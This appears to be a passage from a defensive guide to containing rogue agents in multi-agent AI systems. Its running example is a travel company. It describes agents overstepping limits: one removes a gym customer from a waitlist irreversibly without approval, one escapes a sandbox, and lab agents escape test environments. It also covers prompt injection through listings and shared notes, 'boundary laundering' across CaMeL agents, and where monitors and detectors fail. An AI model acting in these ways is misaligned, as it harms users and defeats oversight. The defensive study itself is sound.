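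The other real cases have similar gaps. The Replit deletion involved only one agent, and the Cline and Miasma attacks spread through ordinary software, not from one agent to another. These incidents show that agents can destroy data and that attackers can reach many agents at once, but none shows honest agents passing on a rogue agent's false results, or waiting on its unfinished tasks, until a whole system failed.

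Direct evidence for that kind of damage therefore comes from laboratories, and much of it from sample systems and artificial tasks. Real cases may go unnoticed. A stolen database or an emptied wallet is obvious, but a wrong hotel price that three agents have copied looks like an ordinary mistake, and a company that doesn't record which agent supplied the price would have no reason to suspect an attack.

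## Limiting what an admitted agent can reach

Card checks and marketplace scanners miss some hostile agents, and other agents turn rogue only after the company has checked them. The travel company therefore has to plan for a hotel agent that is already rogue. It can still control what that agent can read, change and pay for.

Ordinary software outside the model has to enforce these limits, because hostile text can override a written rule. No text can make the hotel agent send an email if it has no way to send one. For this reason, Muruaga (2026) argues in *Bounded Agents* that the harm from prompt injection depends on what the agent is authorized to do, and not only on how well the model resists.

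### A separate identity for each agent

Many people let an agent log in as them. *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post by Fisher and Galluzzo, instead recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that runs it.

At the travel company, the hotel agent's login would then work only for hotel services. The payment service would reject it, so a rogue hotel agent could not pose as the payment agent. The company's records would show which agent made each request, and staff could cut off the hotel agent without stopping the others.

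A separate identity doesn't prevent a rogue agent from misusing the permissions it was granted. The company also has to create, track and withdraw each identity, which is harder when an orchestrator starts sub-agents that last a few minutes. Coding assistants are a particular problem because they usually run under the developer's account, so other systems can't tell the assistant from the developer.

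### Short-lived and narrow credentials

An expiry time limits how long a thief can use a stolen access token. If Cline's publishing token had lasted only an hour, the attacker would have had to release the altered version within that hour. Software can also tie a token to a private key that stays with the agent, so a copy of the token is useless by itself.

These measures make stolen credentials less useful, but they do little while the attacker still controls the agent, because the agent keeps receiving new ones. They also make every agent depend on the service that issues credentials, so bookings stop if that service fails.

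A credential should also cover as little as possible. A2A uses short-lived tokens, but *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) lists overly broad permissions among the protocol's known weaknesses, based on earlier literature and not on testing A2A. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of the OAuth standard, which many services use to grant access without sharing a password. With this extension, the travel company could grant permission to book one hotel in Lisbon for up to 400 euros, rather than to make bookings in general.

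### Authority that shrinks at each delegation

When the orchestrator gives the hotel agent a task, it should pass on only the authority that task needs. Muruaga describes an agent's authority as a scope with four parts:

*S* = (*R*, *A*, *D*, *X*)

Here *R* is the set of resources the agent may use, *A* the types of action it may take, *D* the classes of data it may handle, and *X* the combinations of actions it may not take. Software outside the model combines the orchestrator's scope with the scope defined for the hotel agent's role:

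*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

A permission applies only if both scopes contain it, while a prohibition applies if either does. Suppose the orchestrator may read customer records, search and book, and the hotel role allows searching, booking and emailing hotels. The hotel agent may then only search and book. If it creates a sub-agent, the same rule applies, so the sub-agent can't have more authority than the hotel agent.

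Muruaga proves that an agent's reach can never grow along such a chain, provided each agent inherits a record of what the agents above it have used. For example, if the orchestrator has a budget of 900 euros and has spent 300 on flights, the hotel agent can spend at most 600. The proof doesn't guarantee that reach shrinks. If the company defines the hotel role too generously, the hotel agent receives everything the orchestrator has.

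Cai and colleagues propose a similar limit for sub-agents. If *ρ(b)* is the role of sub-agent *b* and *τ* lists the resources each role may use, then:

Access(*b*) ⊆ *τ*(*ρ(b)*)

Researchers who attacked an unmodified copy of OpenClaw showed that it did not enforce this limit. They also suggest that a parent agent pass on only the memory relevant to the sub-agent's role, which would reduce the chance of passing on hostile content.

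With reduced authority, the hotel agent can still get a passport number by asking the orchestrator, which is allowed to read it. To prevent this, the company has to check the request against both agents' permissions.

Prohibiting certain combinations of actions, as in *X*, offers some further protection. The company might allow agents to read confidential records and to send messages outside, but never both in the same session. When Muruaga applied a full list of such rules to InjecAgent, they blocked all 544 data-theft cases. When he removed one rule, 39.9% of those cases succeeded. The rules were much weaker against attacks that needed only one permitted action, and 60.4% of InjecAgent's direct-harm cases still worked. An attacker could also read the data in one session and send it in another, as the false airline note from Monday could allow on Friday.

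The controls moderately reduced task completion. Muruaga tested them with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Completion fell by 13.9 percentage points when the controls refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve such actions. He tested the delegation rules separately in 99 scenarios, with chains of two to eight hops, and they worked as intended in every scenario. He designed both the system and those scenarios, and there are no results from a working company.

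### Identity standards and official guidance in 2026

There is still no settled standard for agent identity. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of NIST, plans to show companies how to apply existing identity standards to agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) described the plan in February in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* and asked for comments by April 2. The candidate standards include OAuth, MCP and SPIFFE, a framework that gives running programs cryptographic identities.

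The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In November, NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the status as "soliciting comments". ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the page's term for AI.) The centre had released a summary of the comments, but the page did not yet list the practical guide the project is meant to produce.

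The first phase will also leave out external agents from untrusted sources, so it should help the travel company manage its own hotel agent, but not a car-hire agent from an open registry.

Official guidance for operators is more developed but less technical. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies on May 1, 2026, advises organizations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks, with strict controls on privileges, strong identity management and human oversight. Spending customers' money would probably not count as a low-risk task.

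### Sandboxes and read-only startup files

Ge argues that the operating system should enforce a sandbox's limits on files, programs and network addresses, because the operating system doesn't interpret the agent's text, so arguments in that text can't change what it allows.

If a hostile skill reached the hotel agent, a sandbox could stop the skill's script from reading the company's cloud keys or installing a program that starts at login. The script could still use whatever the hotel agent needs for its work, for example by sending a guest's details to a hotel website that the sandbox allows. A sandbox also fails if the agent can start a process outside it, as Codex did in Forever Security's test.

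In Ge's experiments, the sandbox, permission checks and logging together added only about 18 milliseconds per action, although the prototype used a lighter form of isolation than Ge recommends for real use. The loss of access is a bigger drawback than the delay. A coding assistant without a network connection can't download a package it needs, and every exception the developer makes also gives an attacker more access.

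The company can also make startup instruction files read-only. This would stop an attack like AgentWorm from making an agent save hostile text in them, because the operating system would block the change whichever tool the agent used. Zhang and colleagues tested a sandbox against AgentWorm but did not test read-only files.

Making the startup file read-only doesn't protect the agent's memory or the shared notebook. It also doesn't help when someone else plants the file, as happened in the Downloads folder. And because the agent can no longer update its own guidance, a person has to record a customer's lasting preferences in the file or give the agent a less trusted place to store them.

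### Labels that record where data came from

The payment agent can't tell whether an account number in the notebook came from the company's records or from a hotel owner's listing. Software can label each number with its source when it first enters the system, then apply a rule that blocks payments to accounts that came from listings, however convincing the note is.

The label has to survive copying and summarizing, so systems usually give each result the labels of everything that went into it. Garby and Gordon (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, designed a programming language that does this for every value. They proved that changes to untrusted inputs can't alter the probabilities of what a trusted observer sees, except by affecting whether the program finishes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs.

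Labels record where a statement came from, but not whether it is true. A price can be correctly labelled as coming from a hotel even if the hotel is lying about it. Labels can also become too restrictive, because a summary that draws on one untrusted page becomes untrusted as a whole. The software has to keep the labels outside the model's text, because an attacker can make a model mistake untrusted data for trusted data, as *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes.

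### CaMeL and the gap between agents

CaMeL, a design from 2025, combines labels with a strict separation between planning and reading. For a hotel search, it would work as follows:

1. A planning model reads the customer's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to call and in what order.
2. An interpreter runs the program. The hotel listings go into the program's variables, where the planning model can't see them.
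3. If the program needs something from the listings, such as the cheapest refundable room, it sends them to a second model that has no tools.
4. The interpreter tracks which sources each value depends on and can check security rules before every tool call.

A hostile listing may lead the second model to pick the wrong room, but it can't add a payment to the program, because the planning model finished writing the program before the listing arrived.

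Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues showed in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026) that this protection can fail when several CaMeL agents work together. They asked an orchestrator to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction, and the orchestrator put a summary of them inside its request to a notification agent. The database agent and the orchestrator followed their original programs, but the notification agent's planning model treated the whole request as trusted. As a result, the notification agent's program included an extra email sending the applicants' details to an outsider.

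The researchers call this boundary laundering. They also proved that whenever agents can pass tool results to one another in their requests and at least one tool returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data influence another agent's plan.

### How multi-CaMeL keeps the two apart

Multi-CaMeL splits each request that one agent sends to another into a *message* and *variables*. The message contains instructions, which the receiving agent's planning model reads. The variables contain data that this model can't see, but its program can fetch a variable by name while running and use it, for example as the body of an email.

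The interpreter enforces one condition on every request. If deps(*message*) is the set of values the message depends on, and *T* is the set of all tool results, then:

deps(*message*) ∩ *T* = ∅

If the travel company's orchestrator tried to put text from a listing into its instructions to the payment agent, the interpreter would reject the request. The orchestrator could instead send the message "pay the hotel the agreed amount", with the hotel and the amount as variables. The variables keep their labels, so the payment agent can still apply rules based on where the values came from.

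Each agent's program then depends only on trusted text. Untrusted data can still affect which of the program's existing branches runs. For example, if the program searches for hostels when no hotel costs less than 100 euros, a false price can trigger or prevent that search.

A reply from another agent counts as a tool result, so a rogue hotel agent could not put instructions into the orchestrator's plan, though it could still return a false price. The guarantee covers only systems in which each agent takes requests from a single parent, and it does not cover the travel company's shared notebook. The current interpreter can also miss some indirect dependencies between values.

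### Attack success and completed tasks

To test multi-CaMeL, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among specialized agents, including a hotel agent, under an orchestrator. They ran 949 tasks with attacks for each model and setting, and 97 without. Each table cell gives the results with no CaMeL, with CaMeL in each agent, and with multi-CaMeL.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
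|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% / 0% / 0% | 69.1% / 53.6% / 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% / 0% / 0% | 86.6% / 73.2% / 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% / 0.5% / 0% | 78.4% / 38.1% / 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% / 0.4% / 0% | 76.3% / 42.3% / 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% / 0% / 0% | 27.8% / 13.4% / 7.2% |

Running CaMeL in each agent stopped all but nine of the 4,745 attacks. Those nine all used boundary laundering, and multi-CaMeL stopped them too. Multi-CaMeL's main advantage is therefore its guarantee, which also covers attacks outside the benchmark.

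Enforcing that guarantee reduced the share of tasks the models completed. GPT-5.5's completion rate fell by 20.6 percentage points, although none of the attacks had worked on it without CaMeL. Fable 5's figures are low partly because it refused many harmless tasks. On the tasks it didn't refuse, completion fell from 91.1% to 84.4%. On a second benchmark, of industrial maintenance tasks, completion fell by 8 points for GPT-5.5 and 20.5 points for Fable 5. Stronger models generally had smaller drops, but even the best completed noticeably fewer tasks.

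Most failures happened because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any results. If a flight turned out to land the next morning, the travel company's system could not change the hotel dates unless the program already allowed for that.

These tests used no security rules, so they don't measure how often an attacker could send a false value, such as a wrong payee, through a permitted step. Rules could block some of those attacks, but Garby and Gordon report that turning on CaMeL's rules halves the number of banking tasks it completes. The tests also used attacks fixed in advance. When tested with *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new attacks, the original CaMeL still kept attack success low, but it again reduced the number of tasks completed.

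### Human approval for irreversible acts

Requiring approval can stop an attack at its last step, just before the harm becomes permanent. In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes for its user. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, it also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval and could not undo the removal. Although there was no attacker, an approval step could have prevented this.

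The Australian government's *Agentic AI addendum* includes human intervention for irreversible or high-risk actions among its suggested measures. Someone has to decide which actions those are. Muruaga scores each action *a* from 0 to 1 for irreversibility (*ρ*), extent of possible damage (*b*) and sensitivity of the data (*s*), and gives each a weight:

*I(a)* = *w*₁*ρ* + *w*₂*b* + *w*₃*s*

Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and any action scoring above 0.5 needs a person's approval. A non-refundable payment with scores of 1, 0.3 and 0.4 gets 0.67, so it needs approval. A free room reservation with scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 gets 0.16 and goes ahead. Each approval is valid once and only for that exact action, so a rogue agent can't get approval for one payee and then pay another.

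Human approval fails if the approver sees only the rogue agent's summary. An employee checking a hotel payment, for example, needs to see the hotel's account number from the company's own records alongside the one in the agent's request.

People also stop reading approval requests when they get too many. NIST compares this with attackers who send repeated login prompts until the victim approves one. If the travel company made 200 hotel bookings a day and asked for approval three times for each, an employee who spent 20 seconds on each request would need more than three hours a day. If only payments to new accounts needed approval, and these were 5% of bookings, the employee would get ten requests a day. The company could also ask the customer to approve a whole plan before the agents read any outside text.

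### The rogue hotel agent before and after

Suppose the travel company applies all these controls to the hotel agent and sets aside 400 of the customer's 900 euros for the hotel.

| | Before | After | Harm still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Every trip in the shared notebook, files and keys on its server, and passport numbers from the orchestrator | Hotel listings, and the dates, city, number of guests and hotel budget for the current trip | Leaking those trip details to a hotel website |
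| Write | Any note in the notebook, its own startup file, and messages that other agents may follow as instructions | One labelled hotel proposal per trip, which other agents treat as data | Proposing a bad hotel or giving a false price |
| Spend | Whatever the payment agent will pay, to any account | Up to 400 euros per trip, to accounts the company has verified | Choosing an overpriced hotel with a verified account |

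A limit per trip doesn't limit the total. With 200 bookings a day, the rogue agent could still misdirect up to 80,000 euros a day if all the money went to hotels working with the attacker. If the company also limited payments to 2,000 euros per hotel per day, an attacker with one verified hotel could receive at most that amount a day. The company would have to raise that limit for large hotels that regularly receive more than five bookings a day.

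Muruaga's travel tests provide some evidence for these controls. He simulated a fully compromised agent by inserting the attacker's action after the agent's first legitimate step. Without the controls, 90% of attempts to send data out by email succeeded, as did 86.7% of attempts to make unwanted reservations or calendar entries. With the controls, none succeeded. In separate runs, the share of travel tasks completed fell from 59.8% to 55.7% when the system refused actions that needed approval, and stayed at about 60% when a simulated person could approve them.

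The result for unwanted reservations is probably too favourable, because the attacker's actions in those tests were of a different kind from what the user had asked for. In the office tasks, where users also wanted to create calendar entries, 30% of the attacks that tried to create them still succeeded. An overpriced hotel booking is the same kind of action as a good one, so the controls would limit its cost but probably not prevent it.

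### Whether narrow permissions defeat the purpose

Companies use agents partly because they can't list every step of a task in advance. Someone who can predict which files, tools and payments an agent will need could almost write a conventional program instead. Booth and colleagues also ask how to set minimum permissions for an agent whose actions may not be fully predictable. The tasks lost under multi-CaMeL show that this difficulty is real.

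However, an agent can have a wide choice of actions without wide authority. The hotel agent can compare thousands of hotels, weigh a late arrival against a better location and revise its choice several times, with permission only to propose one room for up to 400 euros. None of this requires passport numbers or access to the startup file. If an unusual trip requires more authority, the agent can ask for a temporary extension. Wide authority is also risky without an attacker, as the Replit deletion showed.

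This reply is less convincing for the coding assistant, which may need to read most of the company's code and run programs nobody anticipated. The company can let it work freely in a disposable copy of the project that contains no real passwords or customer data, and review its changes before they reach the other agents. The assistant then remains mostly useful, but the company depends heavily on a reviewer noticing one bad line in a large change.

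## Detecting, removing and recovering from a rogue agent

Narrow permissions limit what a rogue hotel agent can take from each trip, but it can keep recommending overpriced rooms until someone notices. Detection may be slow because a rogue agent can do much of its damage with permissions the company gave it.

### Why each act can look permitted

Synergetic Solutions' *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026), a practice exercise for incident-response teams, describes a fictional company that sells reservation software to hotels. Its support agent, Harbor, reads customers' tickets and makes small corrections to bookings. One morning Harbor starts reading and changing the records of customers its tickets don't mention. Nothing blocks it, because its credential covers every customer's data. The company's policy is to replace such credentials every 90 days, but nobody added Harbor's to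 the list of those to be replaced.

The staff don't know whether Harbor has a fault, an outsider has stolen its key, or a customer has typed an injection into a ticket. In all three cases, the database's log would show a valid credential, an allowed request and a successful change.

Saul (2026), who leads the team that helps Amazon Web Services customers with security incidents, advises companies to prepare by documenting how each system fails and where a compromise could be mistaken for "normal" behaviour.

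### Four things to record about each action

To tell such cases apart, a company needs to know who asked for an action, which agent carried it out, with what authority, and on what data. The false airline note in the travel company's notebook would leave records like these:

| Action | Who asked | Agent | Authority | Data used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read a small airline's notice (Monday) | Customer A | Flight agent | Search airlines' websites | The airline's web page |
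| 2. Wrote a note about a passport check (Monday) | Nobody | Flight agent | Write in the notebook | Action 1 |
| 3. Sent passport details to the checking service (Monday) | Customer A | Flight agent | Send passenger details for a booking | Customer A's record, action 2 |
| 4. Sent passport details to the checking service (Friday) | Customer B | Flight agent | Send passenger details for a booking | Customer B's record, action 2 |

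The flight agent had permission for every action in the table. The problem appears only when someone traces the last column back from action 3 or 4 and finds that the address that received the passport details came from a stranger's web page. Software could raise an alarm whenever customer data is about to go to an address that first appeared in outside text.

Investigators also need to be able to link the records. If the orchestrator numbers each customer's request and every agent logs that number, an investigator can follow one booking through the whole system. But Monday's and Friday's bookings would have different numbers, so each note in the notebook also needs its own identifier.

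Software outside the model should write the log, because a rogue agent could leave out entries or invent them. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) advises organizations to send logs to a separate platform that security staff monitor and protect from tampering. The logs can attract thieves, as Cursor's session records did. The travel company can reduce that risk by logging a reference to the customer's record instead of the passport number. It should still keep the exact text the agent read from outside sources, because investigators will need it.

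### How a graph-based detector works

A person can follow four log entries, but a busy system may produce thousands a day. Some researchers therefore treat the system as a network and train software to find the agents that don't fit. *SAIGuard* uses G-Safeguard, a 2025 detector of this kind, as a standard of comparison for its own method. In outline, such a detector works as follows:

1. It draws the system as a graph, with agents as nodes and message channels as links. *INFA-Guard* (2026) writes the links as a table *A*, in which *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if agent *i* receives messages from agent *j* and 0 if it doesn't.
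2. It converts each agent's latest output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and attaches the list to that agent's node.
3. A graph neural network combines each agent's numbers with those of the agents linked to it, so the result depends on both the agent's output and the messages around it.
4. The network gives each agent a score, and the detector flags any agent whose score is above a threshold.
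5. The detector cuts the flagged agent's links, and the others carry on without its messages.

G-Safeguard learns from examples labelled as attacked or normal, according to *SAIGuard* (2026). A later detector, XG-Guard, needs no labelled attacks. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports that in four test settings XG-Guard matched detectors trained on labelled examples.

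A graph of messages alone would leave out connections made through the travel company's notebook. The detector would have to treat the notebook as another node or record which agents read which notes. *SentinelAgent* (2025) describes an earlier design that examines whole paths as well as single agents and links. Examining paths suits an attack like Monday's, in which only the sequence is suspicious.

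### Test results and false alarms

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, compared graph-based detectors with a method of their own. They reported F1 scores, which combine precision (*P*, the share of flagged agents that are really rogue) with recall (*R*, the share of rogue agents that the detector flags):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The graph-based detectors scored 0.72 when the agents worked in fixed rounds, but 0.38 when each agent started work as tasks arrived. These detectors rely on the messages in a round belonging together. Without rounds, some messages arrive late and some agents are idle, so the graph no longer resembles the graphs the detectors were trained on. The travel company's system works without rounds, since the hotel agent waits for the flight agent's result.

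Timing seems to be a bigger problem than stealthy attacks, in which the rogue agent's messages look harmless. Xu and colleagues also blame these attacks, but the graph-based detectors scored 0.74 and 0.46 on them, slightly better than across all attack types.

An F1 score doesn't show how many of a detector's alarms are false. A score of 0.38 could mean that the detector catches 38% of rogue agents and 62% of its alarms are false, or that it catches every rogue agent but about 77% of its alarms are false. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, the travel company would cut off an honest agent about eight times a day if it handled 200 bookings a day and checked four agents during each one.

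Cutting off an agent also stops its useful work. In the tests, systems that isolated suspected agents completed 83% of their tasks, compared with 97% for the method Xu and colleagues designed, which tries to correct the agent instead. It reads the model's internal numbers, called activations, as the agent finishes a reply. If *h* is the agent's activation and *μ* is the average from runs known to be normal, the method measures how far their directions differ:

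*δ* = 1 − cos(*h*, *μ*)

If *δ* is above a threshold, the software shifts the activation towards *μ*. The method scored 0.94 with rounds and 0.93 without, and only 3% of attacks succeeded against it. However, the operator needs access to the model's internals, which rules out most models a company rents over the internet and any agent that belongs to someone else. The correction also leaves the hostile note in the notebook, where the flight agent can read it again.

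There is little evidence on how graph-based detectors handle agents that malfunction without being attacked. *CatchBench* (2026) reviewed how several leading detectors had been tested and found that none of the tests focused on accidental faults, such as an agent working from out-of-date data. Operators therefore can't assume that these detectors will catch such faults, or that an alarm means an attack.

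### Revoking access and isolating the agent

The team in Synergetic Solutions' exercise has to act before it knows the cause. Revoking Harbor's credential is a good first step because it cuts off access whether the agent is faulty, was tricked, or had its credential stolen.

At the travel company, the flight agent may have several credentials, including its own login, keys to the airlines' services and permissions it has passed to sub-agents. Saul recommends listing all of these before an incident. The company should also remove the flight agent's registry entry so that orchestrators stop sending it new work. Revocation may not take effect immediately, because some services accept a token until it expires without checking with the issuer. A token with 40 minutes left could work for that whole time unless the service blocks the agent directly.

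Next, the company cuts the agent's connections to the network, the notebook and other agents, but leaves its program and files in place. This stops flight bookings. Saul suggests that companies decide in advance what they can isolate without halting business, and how much harm doing nothing would cause. The travel company might have employees book flights by hand for a day.

### Why deletion comes late

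Deleting a rogue agent destroys the best record of what happened. The agent's current conversation, the hostile text and the agent's instructions to its sub-agents may exist only in the computer's working memory. CISA advises teams to practise collecting disk images, files and memory captures so that they can preserve this evidence quickly.

Deletion also doesn't remove any part of the compromise that survives elsewhere, as Monday's note did. Worse, the company would no longer know what the flight agent had read before writing its notes, so it couldn't tell which ones to distrust. A readiness checklist from SANS, a security training organization, distinguishes proving that nobody tampered with a company's software from finding no evidence of tampering, and a company that has deleted the evidence can do only the second.

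### Tracing what the agent wrote and created

Once the evidence is safe, investigators can trace backwards from the first suspicious act to the entry point, which here was the airline's web page. They can also trace forwards, listing every note, file, setting, code change and sub-agent that the flight agent produced, then every agent that read or used one of these. They repeat this for each affected agent until they find nothing new.

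*PropGuard* (2026) automates part of this search. A language model starts with the agents that look most suspicious, then uses messages, memory contents and tool outputs from successive rounds to add neighbours they may have influenced. It is instructed to favour adding an agent that received messages from a compromised one, even if its own risk score is only moderate. This is a sensible rule for choosing what to inspect, because checking an honest agent wastes some time but missing a compromised one can undo the clean-up. If the company used the same rule to choose what to delete, it would lose many good notes.

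Some effects are outside the company's systems. The company can't recall the passport details, so it has to warn the customers, and it may have to ask airlines to cancel bookings.

### Five stores cleaned at 95% each

Suppose the trace leads to five stores: the notebook, the flight agent's memory, the hotel agent's memory, the agents' settings and the backups. The company clears each one or restores it from a copy made before Monday. If each clean-up has a 95% chance of success, independently of the others, then:

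P(all five are clean) = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

The company therefore has almost a one-in-four chance of leaving something behind. To be 95% sure of clearing all five stores, it would need about 99% reliability for each. A second check of every store that found 95% of what the first had missed would raise the chance of clearing them all to about 98.8%. The second check would have to use a different method, because repeating the same search would probably miss the same note again.

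The clean-ups may not be independent. If the company mistakenly thinks the attack began on Tuesday, it may restore all five stores from backups that already contain the note. In the extreme case, all five clean-ups succeed or fail together. The chance of complete success is then 95%, but a failure leaves every store compromised.

One missed store can also contaminate the others. *MEMSAD* (2026) applies a standard model of epidemics to *N* agents that share a memory. If *S* agents are susceptible and *I* are infected, the number infected at the next step is:

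*I*(*t* + 1) = *I*(*t*) + *βS*(*t*)*I*(*t*)/*N* − *γI*(*t*)

Here *β* is the transmission rate and *γ* is the recovery rate. In this model the infection always dies out, because agents that recover are immune and nothing reintroduces the infection. Neither assumption holds for a clean flight agent that still reads a hostile notebook. The company should therefore keep the agents disconnected until it has cleaned every store they share.

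### Readmitting the agent in stages

The company can first run the restored flight agent on copies of old requests, with no access to real services. These have to include requests involving the small airline that Wednesday's test booking left out. Next, the agent can search for real flights while an employee makes the bookings. After that, it can book a few cheap tickets itself, with new credentials and a low spending limit, before it gets its normal permissions back. At each stage, staff compare its log with the pattern from Monday and cut it off again if it is about to send passenger details somewhere unexpected.

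### The US agencies' practices for laboratories

The October 2026 paper by NIST, NSA and CISA arranges its ten voluntary practices in five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; readiness of the organization and its staff |
| Detect | Monitoring for unexpected activity; testing and securing the monitors |
| Respond | Collecting and analysing evidence; stopping undesired activity |
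| Recover | Verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work |
| Report | Coordinating with affected parties; notifying government; informing the public |

The agencies wrote their recommendations mainly for organizations that train or test very capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the recommendations followed a summer in which Google, Meta and other companies reported escapes from test environments, similar to the escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic. Many researchers at such companies think there may have been hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes.

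Several of the practices would suit the travel company too. The agencies recommend deciding in advance how to respond to specific scenarios, building ways to block or terminate an agent quickly, and running drills. They also recommend looking for places where a compromise could persist and for channels that agents could use without authorization. Organizations should define near-misses as well as incidents, so a blocked attempt to send out passport details would deserve investigation even though no data left the company.

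Another recommendation is to use each computing environment only once. This leaves an agent fewer places to hide something for later, but an operator who discards an environment too soon also loses the evidence in it.

The paper's focus on uninstructed behaviour matters most for recovery. If a model cheats or escapes without an attacker, the cause may be the model or the task, so restoring the same agent from a clean copy may also restore the problem. If hostile text caused the flight agent to go rogue, the company may be able to use the same model again after removing the text and blocking the route it came through.

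Johnson also reports that the guidance warns against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Chris Painter, president of METR, which evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that leading companies rely almost entirely on such monitoring during tests because people can't read all the data.

### Victims outside the laboratory

In December, Parnes (2026) argued in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents* that the agencies' approach leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies' paper does recommend that laboratories create channels for outsiders to report incidents, and one of its ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties. But these recommendations are voluntary, and they are written for the laboratory, not for the company whose systems its agent has entered.

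That company has much less information than the laboratory. It can see what happened on its own machines, while the laboratory has the agent's instructions, its conversation and the log of its tool calls. Without these, the company may not know what the agent was looking for or whether it left anything behind. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body, so a laboratory could report the incident without telling the company anything useful.

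The SANS checklist is more practical for victims. Companies can use it to check whether their plans cover a breach caused by a supplier's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what they owe their own customers. They can also use it to plan for their AI provider refusing to process files from the attack, which could happen if the files contain malicious code. They would then need a model that they run themselves.

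### CISA's call for faster containment

CISA published its alert on November 30, 2026, after responding to many intrusions at government bodies and critical infrastructure operators. The attackers had used agents to automate parts of their work. According to CISA, such tools let attackers work faster and against more targets, but don't change their techniques or the weaknesses they exploit.

The CISA alert is about outsiders who use agents, not rogue agents inside a company's own system, but its containment advice applies to both. CISA recommends naming the people responsible for each system and authorizing them in advance to take containment steps the organization has already tested. This advance authorization is one of the main points of *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026). The Binance thieves emptied five wallets within four minutes, and an employee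 who had to find a manager before acting could easily have taken longer.

*US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that the FBI's director promoted Countershift the day after the alert. Countershift is a six-step programme meant to help organizations prepare, respond faster and report intrusions sooner.

A company can follow CISA's advice and still involve executives more in pausing and restarting projects, which Johnson says the October paper calls for. The employee on duty can cut off one agent at once, and an executive can decide whether to restart it. Stopping the flight agent by mistake loses a few hours of bookings, but restarting it too early could expose more passports.

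### Who can revoke an agent that several organizations use

If the rogue agent is the outside car-hire agent, the travel company can't take all these steps itself. A2A has no central authority that can withdraw an agent everywhere, so each organization can revoke only what it controls.

| Organization | What it can stop | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Car-hire firm | The agent itself and the firm's signing key | Use of data the agent has already passed on |
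| Travel company | Its own tasks, payments and credentials for the agent | The agent's work for other clients |
| Registry owner | The agent's listing | Calls from orchestrators that saved its address |
| Any service that issued the agent a credential | That credential | Access through other credentials |

If an intruder compromised the car-hire agent, the travel company should first tell the firm that runs it, which can stop the agent for everyone. If the firm is hostile, the travel company has to cut its own connection to the agent and warn the registry owner, who can remove the listing but can't make other clients stop using the agent.

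The car-hire agent may also have sent the driver's details to an insurer's agent that the travel company has never heard of. Only the car-hire firm and the insurer would have records of that. The travel company should require access to such records in its contract before it sends the first booking, because an open registry may give it no way to demand them later.
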